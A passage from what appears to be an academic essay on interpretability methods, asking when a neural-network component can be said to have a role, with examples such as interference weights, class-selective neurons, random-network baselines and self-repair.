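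A broader version of the problem is whether training selects for anything about the world beyond the text. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the only standard for a model's internal states in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is how well they help to fit the data. A false picture of the world that predicted the text more efficiently would meet this standard. Grindrod similarly points out that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient means of predicting text, and a means can have a function, as the heart's pumping does. Their reply shows how training could select for tracking the world, but to establish that it did so for a particular component, researchers would need text on which tracking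 the world and tracking word patterns lead to different predictions. A label such as "responds to French text" avoids this difficulty because it concerns only the text.

### Formation, maintenance and use

Saying that training selected a component can mean that training explains why the component first formed, or what maintains it at the end of training. Neither explanation establishes what the component does once people use the model. Why the component formed, what maintains it and what it does in use can have different answers when developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

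Suppose a model reads a claim and answers "yes" or "no", and one of its components responds to claims in capital letters. In the pretraining text, the reply to such a claim is "yes" 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The component therefore learns to add 1.386 to the logit of "yes", which gives that answer the correct probability of 0.8. In the fine-tuning examples, every claim in capitals happens to be false, so the right answer is always "no". Gradient descent reverses the component's output, and by the end of fine-tuning it adds 2 to the logit of "no". A user then types a true claim in capitals. Without the component, the model would give each answer a probability of 0.5.

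| Text on which the loss is measured | What the component does | Loss with it | Loss without it | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, at the end of pretraining | Adds 1.386 to "yes" | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Fine-tuning examples, at the start | Adds 1.386 to "yes" | 1.609 | 0.693 | −0.916 |
| Fine-tuning examples, at the end | Adds 2 to "no" | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.566 |
| A true claim in capitals, in use | Adds 2 to "no" | 2.127 | 0.693 | −1.434 |

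The component formed because it helped the model predict agreement. By the end of training, it persists because it helps the model reject false claims, and in use it leads the model to deny a true one. It responds to capital letters throughout, so a list of the inputs that activate it would not reveal these changes.

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced terms for this kind of history in 1982. They called a feature an adaptation if natural selection built it for its current use, and an exaptation if it arose for some other use, or for none, and organisms later co-opted it. One of their examples was feathers, which may have first evolved to keep animals warm and only later helped them fly. If selection then modifies a co-opted feature for its new use, those modifications are adaptations. In the invented model, the weights that detect capitals are an exaptation for rejecting false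 claims, since pretraining built them for something else. The weights that push towards "no" are an adaptation, because fine-tuning gave them their present values for that purpose. If a growing circuit takes over the neurons of a failing one, as Olah suggests, that would also be co-option.

Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for adaptations and called what exaptations do "effects". Garson's theory is more permissive. It bases functions on recent selection, so a co-opted part can gain a new one. He also accepts that one structure can have conflicting functions from different selection processes. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to make us pursue food and sex, and then acquired the function of making an addict pursue cocaine instead during the addict's lifetime. If both stages of training count as selection, a component could also have conflicting functions.

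Hofweber and colleagues argue that when developers reward truthful answers, fine-tuning can select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, so that truth becomes part of what those states are for. Grindrod thinks fine-tuning is too marginal for this, since models were already impressive before it, and he finds it odd that such a small step would determine whether a model's states are about anything. His argument has some force for a model as a whole, but it doesn't apply to single components. A brief period of fine-tuning can reverse what one component does and leave thousands of others unchanged, so the effect of fine-tuning has to be checked separately for each component. Hofweber and colleagues do not measure any component, so their argument also leaves this effect open.

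### Which conclusions need selection

If the loss currently depends on a component, that is enough to show that the model relies on it, or to predict that further training would preserve it. Neither conclusion requires rivals, a population or a theory of function, but both hold only for the kind of text on which the researcher measured the loss. In the invented case, measuring the loss on the fine-tuning examples would show that the model relies on the component to answer correctly, but would not reveal the harm the component does to a user whose claim is true.

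Explaining why a component formed requires knowing its history, but it doesn't require showing that the component was selected in Garson's sense. If the component grew because it reduced a particular error, a history showing this is a complete causal explanation, even if the component never had a competitor.

A researcher needs the full selected-effect account to say that a component is malfunctioning, or that it has a job it can no longer do. Present dependence cannot support such a claim, because a component that has stopped helping has no helpfulness to measure. A causal role in Cummins's sense can support it only after someone chooses a capacity, whereas Garson holds that functions do not depend on anyone's interests. Even the full account may not settle the matter. In the invented model's fine-tuning examples, every claim in capitals was false, so the component's history fits both selection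 for rejecting false claims and selection for answering "no" to capital letters. When the component denies a true claim in capitals, it fails under the first description but works under the second.

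## Whether a component can act without serving the model

The activity and constraint views differ on whether a component has a role if it changes a model's outputs without improving its predictions, as P did in the two-token example. It has no role on the constraint view, because nothing it does would lead training to keep it, but it does on a simple version of the activity view, because it performs an operation that a researcher can measure. The difference matters in practice because researchers have found many candidates for such components in trained networks. The best evidence concerns single connections in a very small language model.

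### Why superposition creates unwanted connections

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The connections between them then overlap too, a problem that *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls weight superposition.

Suppose that a layer with two dimensions has to carry five features, and that the next layer has to recover each of them. The network can give each feature a direction, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is then the cosine of the angle between them:

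| Connection from a feature to | Strength the task calls for | Actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | 1 |
| Each of its two neighbours | 0 | 0.309 |
| Each of the two features farther away | 0 | −0.809 |

The network has 25 of these connections but stores only ten numbers, two for each direction. The connections are virtual weights, which are products of the stored weights. Gradient descent can't set just one of the 20 unwanted connections to zero, because it would have to move a direction, which would change other connections too. If two features 144 degrees apart are active together, each receives 1 from itself and −0.809 from the other, for a total of 0.191. The absent feature between them receives 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. The arrangement is useful only if features are rarely active at the same time.

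The 20 unwanted connections are interference weights, which are either irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. To study such weights, Olah and colleagues trained two small networks, from different random seeds, to reproduce 100 features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 2 percent of the time. Of each network's 10,000 virtual weights, the task needs only the 100 that connect a feature to itself. These real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly across the two networks, while the interference weights became more regular but still did not match.

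Convergence across runs therefore separates useful connections from useless ones in this network, where the right answer is known. Size alone would do nearly as well in a network this simple, since the real weights are mostly the large ones. But when Olah and colleagues built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. They describe all of this work as very preliminary. It shows that superposition can produce interference weights, but not how common they are in a model trained on text.

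Two definitions of an interference weight can give different answers about the same weight. In the first, interference is the difference between the network's virtual weights and those that a larger network, with room for every feature, would learn. The second is based on whether the loss rises when each virtual weight is removed in turn.

### Effect and benefit in a one-layer language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the definition based on the loss to a real but tiny language model. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model with one attention layer, one layer of neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million weights. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers also trained a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the neuron layer using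 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get a separate virtual weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. The 2.9 million weights expand to about 331 million virtual ones because connections that shared a 256-dimensional channel now each have their own weight.

They scored virtual weights in two ways. The measure of effectiveness is

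effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a).

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to the probability p that the model gives it. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. For P and Q it gives 0.098 nats, close to the exact value of 0.111. It uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a weight affects only one token's logit, the variance is p(1 − p)a², where p and a are the values for that token.

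Helpfulness is again the average rise in loss on ablation. For a weight that adds a to a single token's logit, the rise at one position is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−a))) + a

if that token is the correct one, and the same expression without the final a if it is not. Two invented weights show how far size, effectiveness and helpfulness can come apart:

| | Large weight to an implausible token | Smaller weight to a plausible token |
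|---|---|---|
| Amount added to the logit | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the token | 0.000001 | 0.3 |
| Effectiveness | 0.0000045 | 0.105 |
| Helpfulness where the token is correct | (never correct) | 0.790 |
| Helpfulness where it is wrong | −0.00000095 | −0.210 |

The smaller weight has over 20,000 times the effect of the larger one. It helps at some positions and hurts at others, and with these numbers it helps on average if its token is correct more than 21 percent of the time. The larger weight can never help because it raises the logit of a token that is always wrong.

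Turner and colleagues found that the largest virtual weight running directly from the token "IN" to their model's logits promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few were also plausible continuations in capitals. For example, the model can predict "E" after "IN" to complete ACETYLCHOLINE, which occurs in capitalised titles of academic papers.

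The model's weights show that "IN" promotes "utions". The network does perform this operation, but it has never improved a prediction on the training text. The weight persists partly because training puts little pressure on it. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, which is tiny here, and any change to this connection would also disturb others that matter more.

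A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text promote fragments of Chinese characters and are very helpful. But another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its largest weights connect to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective and harmful. Ranking that feature's weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, though some of its most harmful weights stayed among the helpful ones near the top.

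To see whether these examples were typical, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the model, sampling more heavily at the extremes of effectiveness. The least effective weights had helpfulness close to zero. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

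They also removed weights in order, beginning with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats, so most of its connections contribute very little. But a weight can have an effect without helping the model. In another sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average and 12.7 percent had no effect at all. The remaining 40 percent or so were harmful on average, many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones, and the researchers estimate that keeping a well-chosen 2.4 percent of the weights would preserve 90 percent of the total benefit.

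The share of this model that is interference therefore depends on whether one counts connections or adds up their effects, much as ENCODE's figure depended on counting every base with a biochemical signal equally. Close to half of the connections do nothing or do slight harm, but those that help account for the overwhelming majority of the total effect. This is fairly favorable to the activity view, because a large effect on the outputs, averaged over text like the training data, is a good though imperfect sign that a connection is useful, and a much better sign than a large weight.

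Some aspects of the study limit what it can show about larger models. Training stopped while the loss was still falling, so further training might have removed some of the harmful weights, although the toy networks kept their interference weights after full training. The transcoder leaves an error that the analysis does not attribute to any weight, and some of its features still respond to unrelated things. The "IN" example avoids that difficulty because tokens and logits need no transcoder. Removing many weights together can have effects that removing them one at a time does not reveal. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have taken too much computation, even for a model this small.

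More basically, a virtual weight may not be a component at all. Pruning methods usually remove weights that training can adjust one by one, but as Turner and colleagues point out, no edit to the original model corresponds to removing a single virtual weight. A defender of the activity view could say that the component is the stored matrix, which does serve the model, and that "utions" is an unfortunate consequence of it, like the noise of the heart. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that some accurate descriptions of a network's operations do not describe a role. Researchers get those descriptions by reading weights between interpretable units, the same procedure they use to find circuits.

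### Neurons that respond to one class

The "utions" weight was harmful throughout. Class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one category of image than to others, have a more complicated history. Researchers have often taken such a neuron to be the network's detector for the category. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these neurons matter more than others. They scored each one by

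selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two).

A neuron whose activation averages 3 on pandas and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and one that responds only to pandas scores 1.

They then ablated neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's score with the damage to the network's performance on new images. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In a larger one that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. (In this and the other image networks, a unit was a whole channel.) In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, highly selective units were also no more important than others.

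Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that redundancy may have hidden the importance of selective neurons, because selectivity did appear to be beneficial when another group removed many neurons together. They also point out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself, by minimising

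classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of one image classifier by more than 2 percent. In another, average selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. Further checks showed that most of the selectivity had disappeared rather than moved from single units to combinations of units.

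It is puzzling that ordinary training produces class-selective neurons if networks can do without them. To find out why it does, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, examined checkpoints of ResNet-50, the image classifier described earlier. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

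Ablating the most selective units in the early and intermediate layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the pattern was weak in one of the three groups of layers. The researchers also penalised selectivity at different times. Networks penalised from the start were significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, but networks penalised only from the fifth epoch did about as well. This is the best evidence so far for the vestiges that Saphra expected to find in trained models, because selectivity in these layers contributes something early in training and what remains of it later contributes little.

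The word "vestige" needs some qualification. At every stage of training, removing random units from these layers did more damage than removing the selective ones, so the selective units were never the most important. Ranadive and colleagues do not know how selectivity helps early in training. They suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so that later layers can reuse crude class signals from earlier ones, and they found that representations in early and late layers were more alike at that stage. Suppressing class-selective neurons late in training made little difference in ResNet-50, and only one of Leavitt and Morcos's networks clearly improved without them, so the results do not support Biderman and colleagues' description of these neurons as generally harmful remnants.

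### Responses that need no purpose

A class-selective neuron was at least useful at one time, but other responses may arise by accident. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that the network has more features than neurons, so some neurons have to represent more than one. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) shows by theory and experiment that polysemanticity can also arise when there are plenty of neurons. The random starting weights sometimes assign two features to one neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap because of regularisation (penalties that keep weights or activations small) or noise in the neurons.

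In such a case, each of the neuron's two responses may be useful to the model, but their combination in one neuron is accidental and not useful. A researcher who looked for a purpose behind the combination, such as a concept that unites commas with words for illnesses, would be mistaken.

Untrained networks, the null model described earlier, provide a stricter test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to the features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions were the models before their first training step. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

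A language model then wrote labels for a sample of features. To grade each label, the researchers gave a language model passages with marked tokens, only some of which had activated the feature, and asked it to use the label to identify the correct markings. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks received similar grades. In the smallest models, trained networks did better than random ones. A control that represented each token with new random noise at every occurrence scored near chance, so the grades carried some information.

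The labels for random networks aren't false, because a random network still passes on information about which token it has received, and some direction in its activations will reliably respond to a word such as "the". Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. Features in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests that those features represent something more abstract. The grades did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features, and they cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

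Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. In the interpretability version, a simple probe trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

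Their remedy is to run the same analysis on a set of random networks and ask how often they match the trained one. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

The test compared trained BERT with 20 random versions of it. Every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than chance, but no layer was distinguishable from the random models. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were. The sentiment result is weaker evidence against the trained layers than it seems, because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained model, p rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained model's advantage also grew in its later layers.

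### Misleading labels and misleading patches

Results from trained networks can also mislead. In the 2021 study of BERT mentioned earlier, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators gave one direction different meanings on different datasets, an effect they called an interpretability illusion. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly cover only the extreme end of its responses, and what they have in common depends on the dataset's contents.

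A better dataset can expose this kind of mistake, but patching, which is supposed to be the stronger method, can produce a related illusion. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a layer's activations, hoping to change a single variable. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised the objection about dormant pathways, mentioned earlier, against this practice. A layer with just two numbers, x and y, shows how such a pathway can mislead. Suppose x is 1 when the text is about Paris and −1 when it is about Rome, but nothing later in the network uses x. The output depends entirely on y, which is 0 for both cities.

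| Activations for the sentence about Rome | x | y | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | −1 | 0 | |
| With x taken from the Paris sentence | 1 | 0 | None |
| With y taken from the Paris sentence | −1 | 0 | None |
| With both taken from it | 1 | 0 | None |
| With only the part along the diagonal between x and y taken from it | 0 | 1 | Changes |

The activation along the diagonal direction differs between the two sentences because the direction includes some of x, and it affects the output because the direction includes some of y. Patching it pushes y to 1, a value y doesn't take in either sentence. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the network uses it to carry the identity of the city to the output. In this example, patching the whole layer exposes the error because the output doesn't change.

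The method's defenders argued that it is useful for prediction and control. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to control a model, because the patch does change the output. But it does not support the claim that the direction has this role when nobody is patching it.

### How far the activity view can answer

Defenders of the activity view can reply that most of these cases involve poor evidence of activity. A response, a readable weight or a successful probe shows that something happens in a component, but on the causal-role account the component has a role in a chosen capacity only if it contributes to that capacity, whatever else it does.

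Requiring evidence of what a component contributes to the network deals completely with the untrained networks. A random transformer cannot predict text, so no feature inside it can contribute to predicting text, however well a label describes the feature's responses. The requirement also works for Bolukbasi's neurons, since the mistake there was to infer a meaning from examples without checking what the neuron does for the rest of the network. In both cases, the requirement would have prevented the mistake without any evidence about training.

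The reply partly works for class-selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who found that ablating a class-selective unit can make a network worse at some classes and better at others, leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. Such a unit may well have a causal role in recognising a particular class, and a test of overall accuracy would miss it. Similarly, Melander and colleagues found that removing a small set of channels largely destroyed the recognition of black widows. But the class that suffered in Zhou's study was not always the one the unit responded to most. So even when a neuron contributes to recognising a class, its responses may suggest the wrong one. A defender of the activity view can accept that too, but only by giving up selectivity as evidence of what a neuron is for.

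Interference weights are a harder case for the activity view because they have measured effects on the output. Whether the "utions" weight has a causal role depends on the capacity under study. If the capacity is predicting text well, the weight detracts from it and so has no role under either the activity view or the constraint view. But to establish this, the researcher has to measure the loss, not just how much the output changes. If the capacity is producing the model's actual outputs, including mistakes, then every weight that affects the output has a role, whether it is helpful or harmful.

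That second choice is legitimate, because somebody trying to explain why a model makes a certain error needs to know which connections cause it, and would learn little from an analysis that had discarded all the harmful ones. But the choice doesn't support the ordinary reading of a statement such as "this connection completes words in capitals", which implies that the connection makes the model better at something. Researchers who adopt the broader capacity should say that they are explaining outputs, since most readers will assume that they are explaining a success.

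The reply is less convincing when researchers have already shown that a component contributes but still describe it wrongly. In Makelov's patches, for example, the patched direction changes the output, so a researcher must also show that the change runs through a pathway active in normal operation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues cite a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks by intervention can, in general, also produce explanations of random networks. A successful intervention is therefore weaker evidence when the researcher could search for an alignment that would make it succeed.

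A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on trained language models, along with versions in which one of these parts stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual tests detect real features, the restricted versions should do much worse on them.

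| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels describe the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because an edit is an intervention. Changing a feature from a partly random autoencoder altered the model's behaviour as precisely as changing one from a fully trained autoencoder. Successful editing is therefore poor evidence that the model itself uses a feature. The result does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones in every respect, because the language model and the rest of each autoencoder were trained. In a separate test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder that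 Korznikov and colleagues tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, while reproducing about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

In a 2017 experiment, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found a similar gap in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers, and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether the chip could still run each of three video games. For many transistors this made no difference, and for many others it stopped all three games. But some transistors were essential to only one game, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded from this that one of them was specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

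No transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each one performs a simple electrical operation in a circuit that, for example, adds or stores numbers, and one game may depend on that operation while another does not. The experiment satisfies half of Cummins's account by showing that the transistor contributes to a specified capacity, since the game cannot run without it. It does not provide the other half, an analysis of how the capacity arises from simpler operations and where the transistor fits among them. Wang and colleagues' evidence for the Name Mover Heads provides part of such an analysis, because it covers what the heads read, what they write and which other heads direct them. If they had shown only that ablating these heads lowers the logit difference, their evidence would have had the same gap as the transistor experiment.

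## Where evidence of constraint misses or misreads a role

Requiring evidence of constraint would rule out the "utions" weight and the labelled features of untrained networks, but it can also rule out useful components. Ablating such a component may hardly change the loss, or a researcher may not find it in a later checkpoint or a second model. A clear rise in the loss after ablation shows that a component matters, but it doesn't show what the component does.

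### Components that work only occasionally

Helpfulness is an average over all the text, so it is small for any component that matters only now and then. Suppose a component lowers the loss by 2 nats on 1 token in 10,000, perhaps because it completes the names of rare medicines. That is a large saving, since it multiplies the probability of the right token by e², or 7.4. But the component's mean helpfulness is only

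2 × 1/10,000 = 0.0002 nats.

Suppose also that on all other tokens, ablating the component raises or lowers the loss slightly at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance over all tokens is then

0.9999 × 0.05² + 0.0001 × 2² − 0.0002² ≈ 0.0029,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.0539. The standard error of an average over n tokens is this number divided by √n. For the mean of 0.0002 to lie two standard errors above zero, the researcher needs

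n = (2 × 0.0539 / 0.0002)² ≈ 290,000 tokens.

Even with 290,000 tokens, the measured average would fall below the threshold of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80 percent takes about 585,000 tokens. Testing all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium on 290,000 tokens each would mean running the model on more than 28 billion tokens. If every neuron were useless, about 2,200 would still pass by chance.

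Training uses far more text than a researcher's sample of 100,000 tokens. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the Pythia language models processed 2.1 million tokens at each training step and 300 billion in all. A context that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would come up about 210 times per step and 30 million times in all. Training could therefore build and keep a component because it is useful, even if a test on the researcher's sample is too weak to detect this constraint.

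The solution is to measure the loss only in the contexts where the component works. There the component lowers the loss by 2 nats, compared with noise of 0.05, so a handful of examples is enough. Finding 30 examples still requires searching about 300,000 tokens, but one run of the model records the activations of every component, while ablation needs a separate run for each.

The researcher has to choose the contexts carefully. To study how other components respond when an attention head is missing, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured each head on the 2 percent of tokens where it raised the logit of the right answer most. Choosing tokens this way would bias a test of whether a head is useful, because nearly every component helps somewhere. If a useless component's effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05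 nats, it will seem to reduce the loss by an average of 0.12 nats on its best 2 percent of tokens.

A safer method is to choose contexts by what activates the component and then measure the loss on new text. Component P in the two-token example would fail this test because it is active and promotes token A in both contexts, although A is right in only one. But choosing contexts this way requires activity-based evidence of what the component responds to.

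### Components with backups

Ablating a component may also have little effect because other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a language model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it.

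When McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer of attention heads, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, and some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

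A backup can greatly reduce a component's measured helpfulness. Suppose a component adds 1 to the right token's logit in a choice between two otherwise equally likely tokens, and a backup adds 0.7 if the component is missing. The loss is 0.313 nats with the component in place. Ablating the component raises the loss by 0.090, to 0.403, but the rise is 0.380 if the researcher also keeps the backup from responding. By restoring 70 percent of the logit, the backup reduces the component's measured helpfulness by more than three quarters. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may be the ones most likely to withstand ablation, in which case a ranking by helpfulness would be least reliable near the top.

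Rushing and Nanda extended the study to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between a head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, many heads showed some self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete. The amount also varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the right token better without the head.

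Part of this compensation occurs without backups, because the model rescales its final activations to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output tends to shrink these activations, so the rescaling enlarges what remains, including other components' contributions to the same answer. By a rough estimate, this compensates for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Researchers can prevent it by holding the scaling factor fixed during the ablation.

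Ablation can also understate a component's role when a later component counteracts it. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that such corrections are common even without ablation. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In one model, the pattern was absent after 5 percent of training, began to appear by 21 percent, and then grew stronger. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted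 its correction to match.

When a later component cancels most of an earlier one's output, the small rise in loss from ablating the earlier one is accurate. The earlier component contributes only 0.3 to the final prediction, so describing its direct output would exaggerate its importance. When the later component is instead a true backup, the model does rely on the first component in normal operation. Training then maintains the ability that the two components share, and ablating either one alone underestimates how much the model depends on that ability.

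Training may have favoured the backups for some reason other than their acting as backups. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2's Backup Name Mover Heads exist because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without this and still repaired itself. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components by accident, so that backups help during training, though they have not tested this. Rushing and Nanda point out that, on more varied text, the Backup Name Movers sometimes copy names even when the main heads are intact. A simpler explanation, then, is that training could keep them for that work alone, and their response to an ablation would be a side effect. On the constraint view, their role would then be copying names, not standing in for other heads.

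*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that redundancy also affects automated circuit searches, which can miss overdetermined components when they work by disrupting them, much as Mueller argued. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) generalizes the method Wang and colleagues used to find the Backup Name Movers. It removes a known circuit and looks for components that have become more important. Rushing and Nanda are still fairly optimistic, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones a researcher includes in a circuit, except in borderline cases.

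### Roles that move between heads

Even if training keeps a component because of what it does, the component may later stop doing it. Tigges and colleagues checked for this across the checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the model with 160 million weights, a head in layer 4 began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

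Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the model still found the indirect object in the same way. At the end of training, its method had three steps much like those in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to producing the answer. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced that step. These shares were stable across checkpoints, even as individual heads took on or lost their roles. They were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer.

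Suppose two heads can both raise the right name's logit, with strengths s₁ and s₂, and the loss depends only on s₁ + s₂. If the best total is 1, training will hold the total at 1, but the loss doesn't determine how the heads divide it. One head could supply the whole total at an early checkpoint and the other at a later one, with the same loss throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady when a head changes, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

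This evidence suggests that training constrains the algorithm rather than the particular head. Partly for this reason, Biderman and colleagues want theories to describe mechanisms at a higher level. Assigning the role to the algorithm preserves the constraint view, but most published roles are assigned to particular heads and neurons. Even a higher-level description may not be enough. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, in which the heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word were in different layers depending on the random seed, and other work in which whole mechanisms differed between runs.

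The finding about the algorithm is also limited, because at each checkpoint Tigges and colleagues counted only heads that passed tests for the expected behaviours. It shows that heads of the same kinds still accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, but details of the algorithm may have changed. They traced the algorithm for only one task in one family of models, and they expect that results could differ on harder tasks.

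Turnover weakens persistence as evidence, but it doesn't affect how much performance the model loses when a component is ablated at a single checkpoint. While the head in layer 4 was copying names, the model's performance may well have depended on it, and an ablation at that checkpoint could establish this. The constraint view is compatible with a role that lasts for only part of training, so if the head later behaves differently, the claim should state the period it covers but need not be withdrawn.

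### Features that a second run does not find

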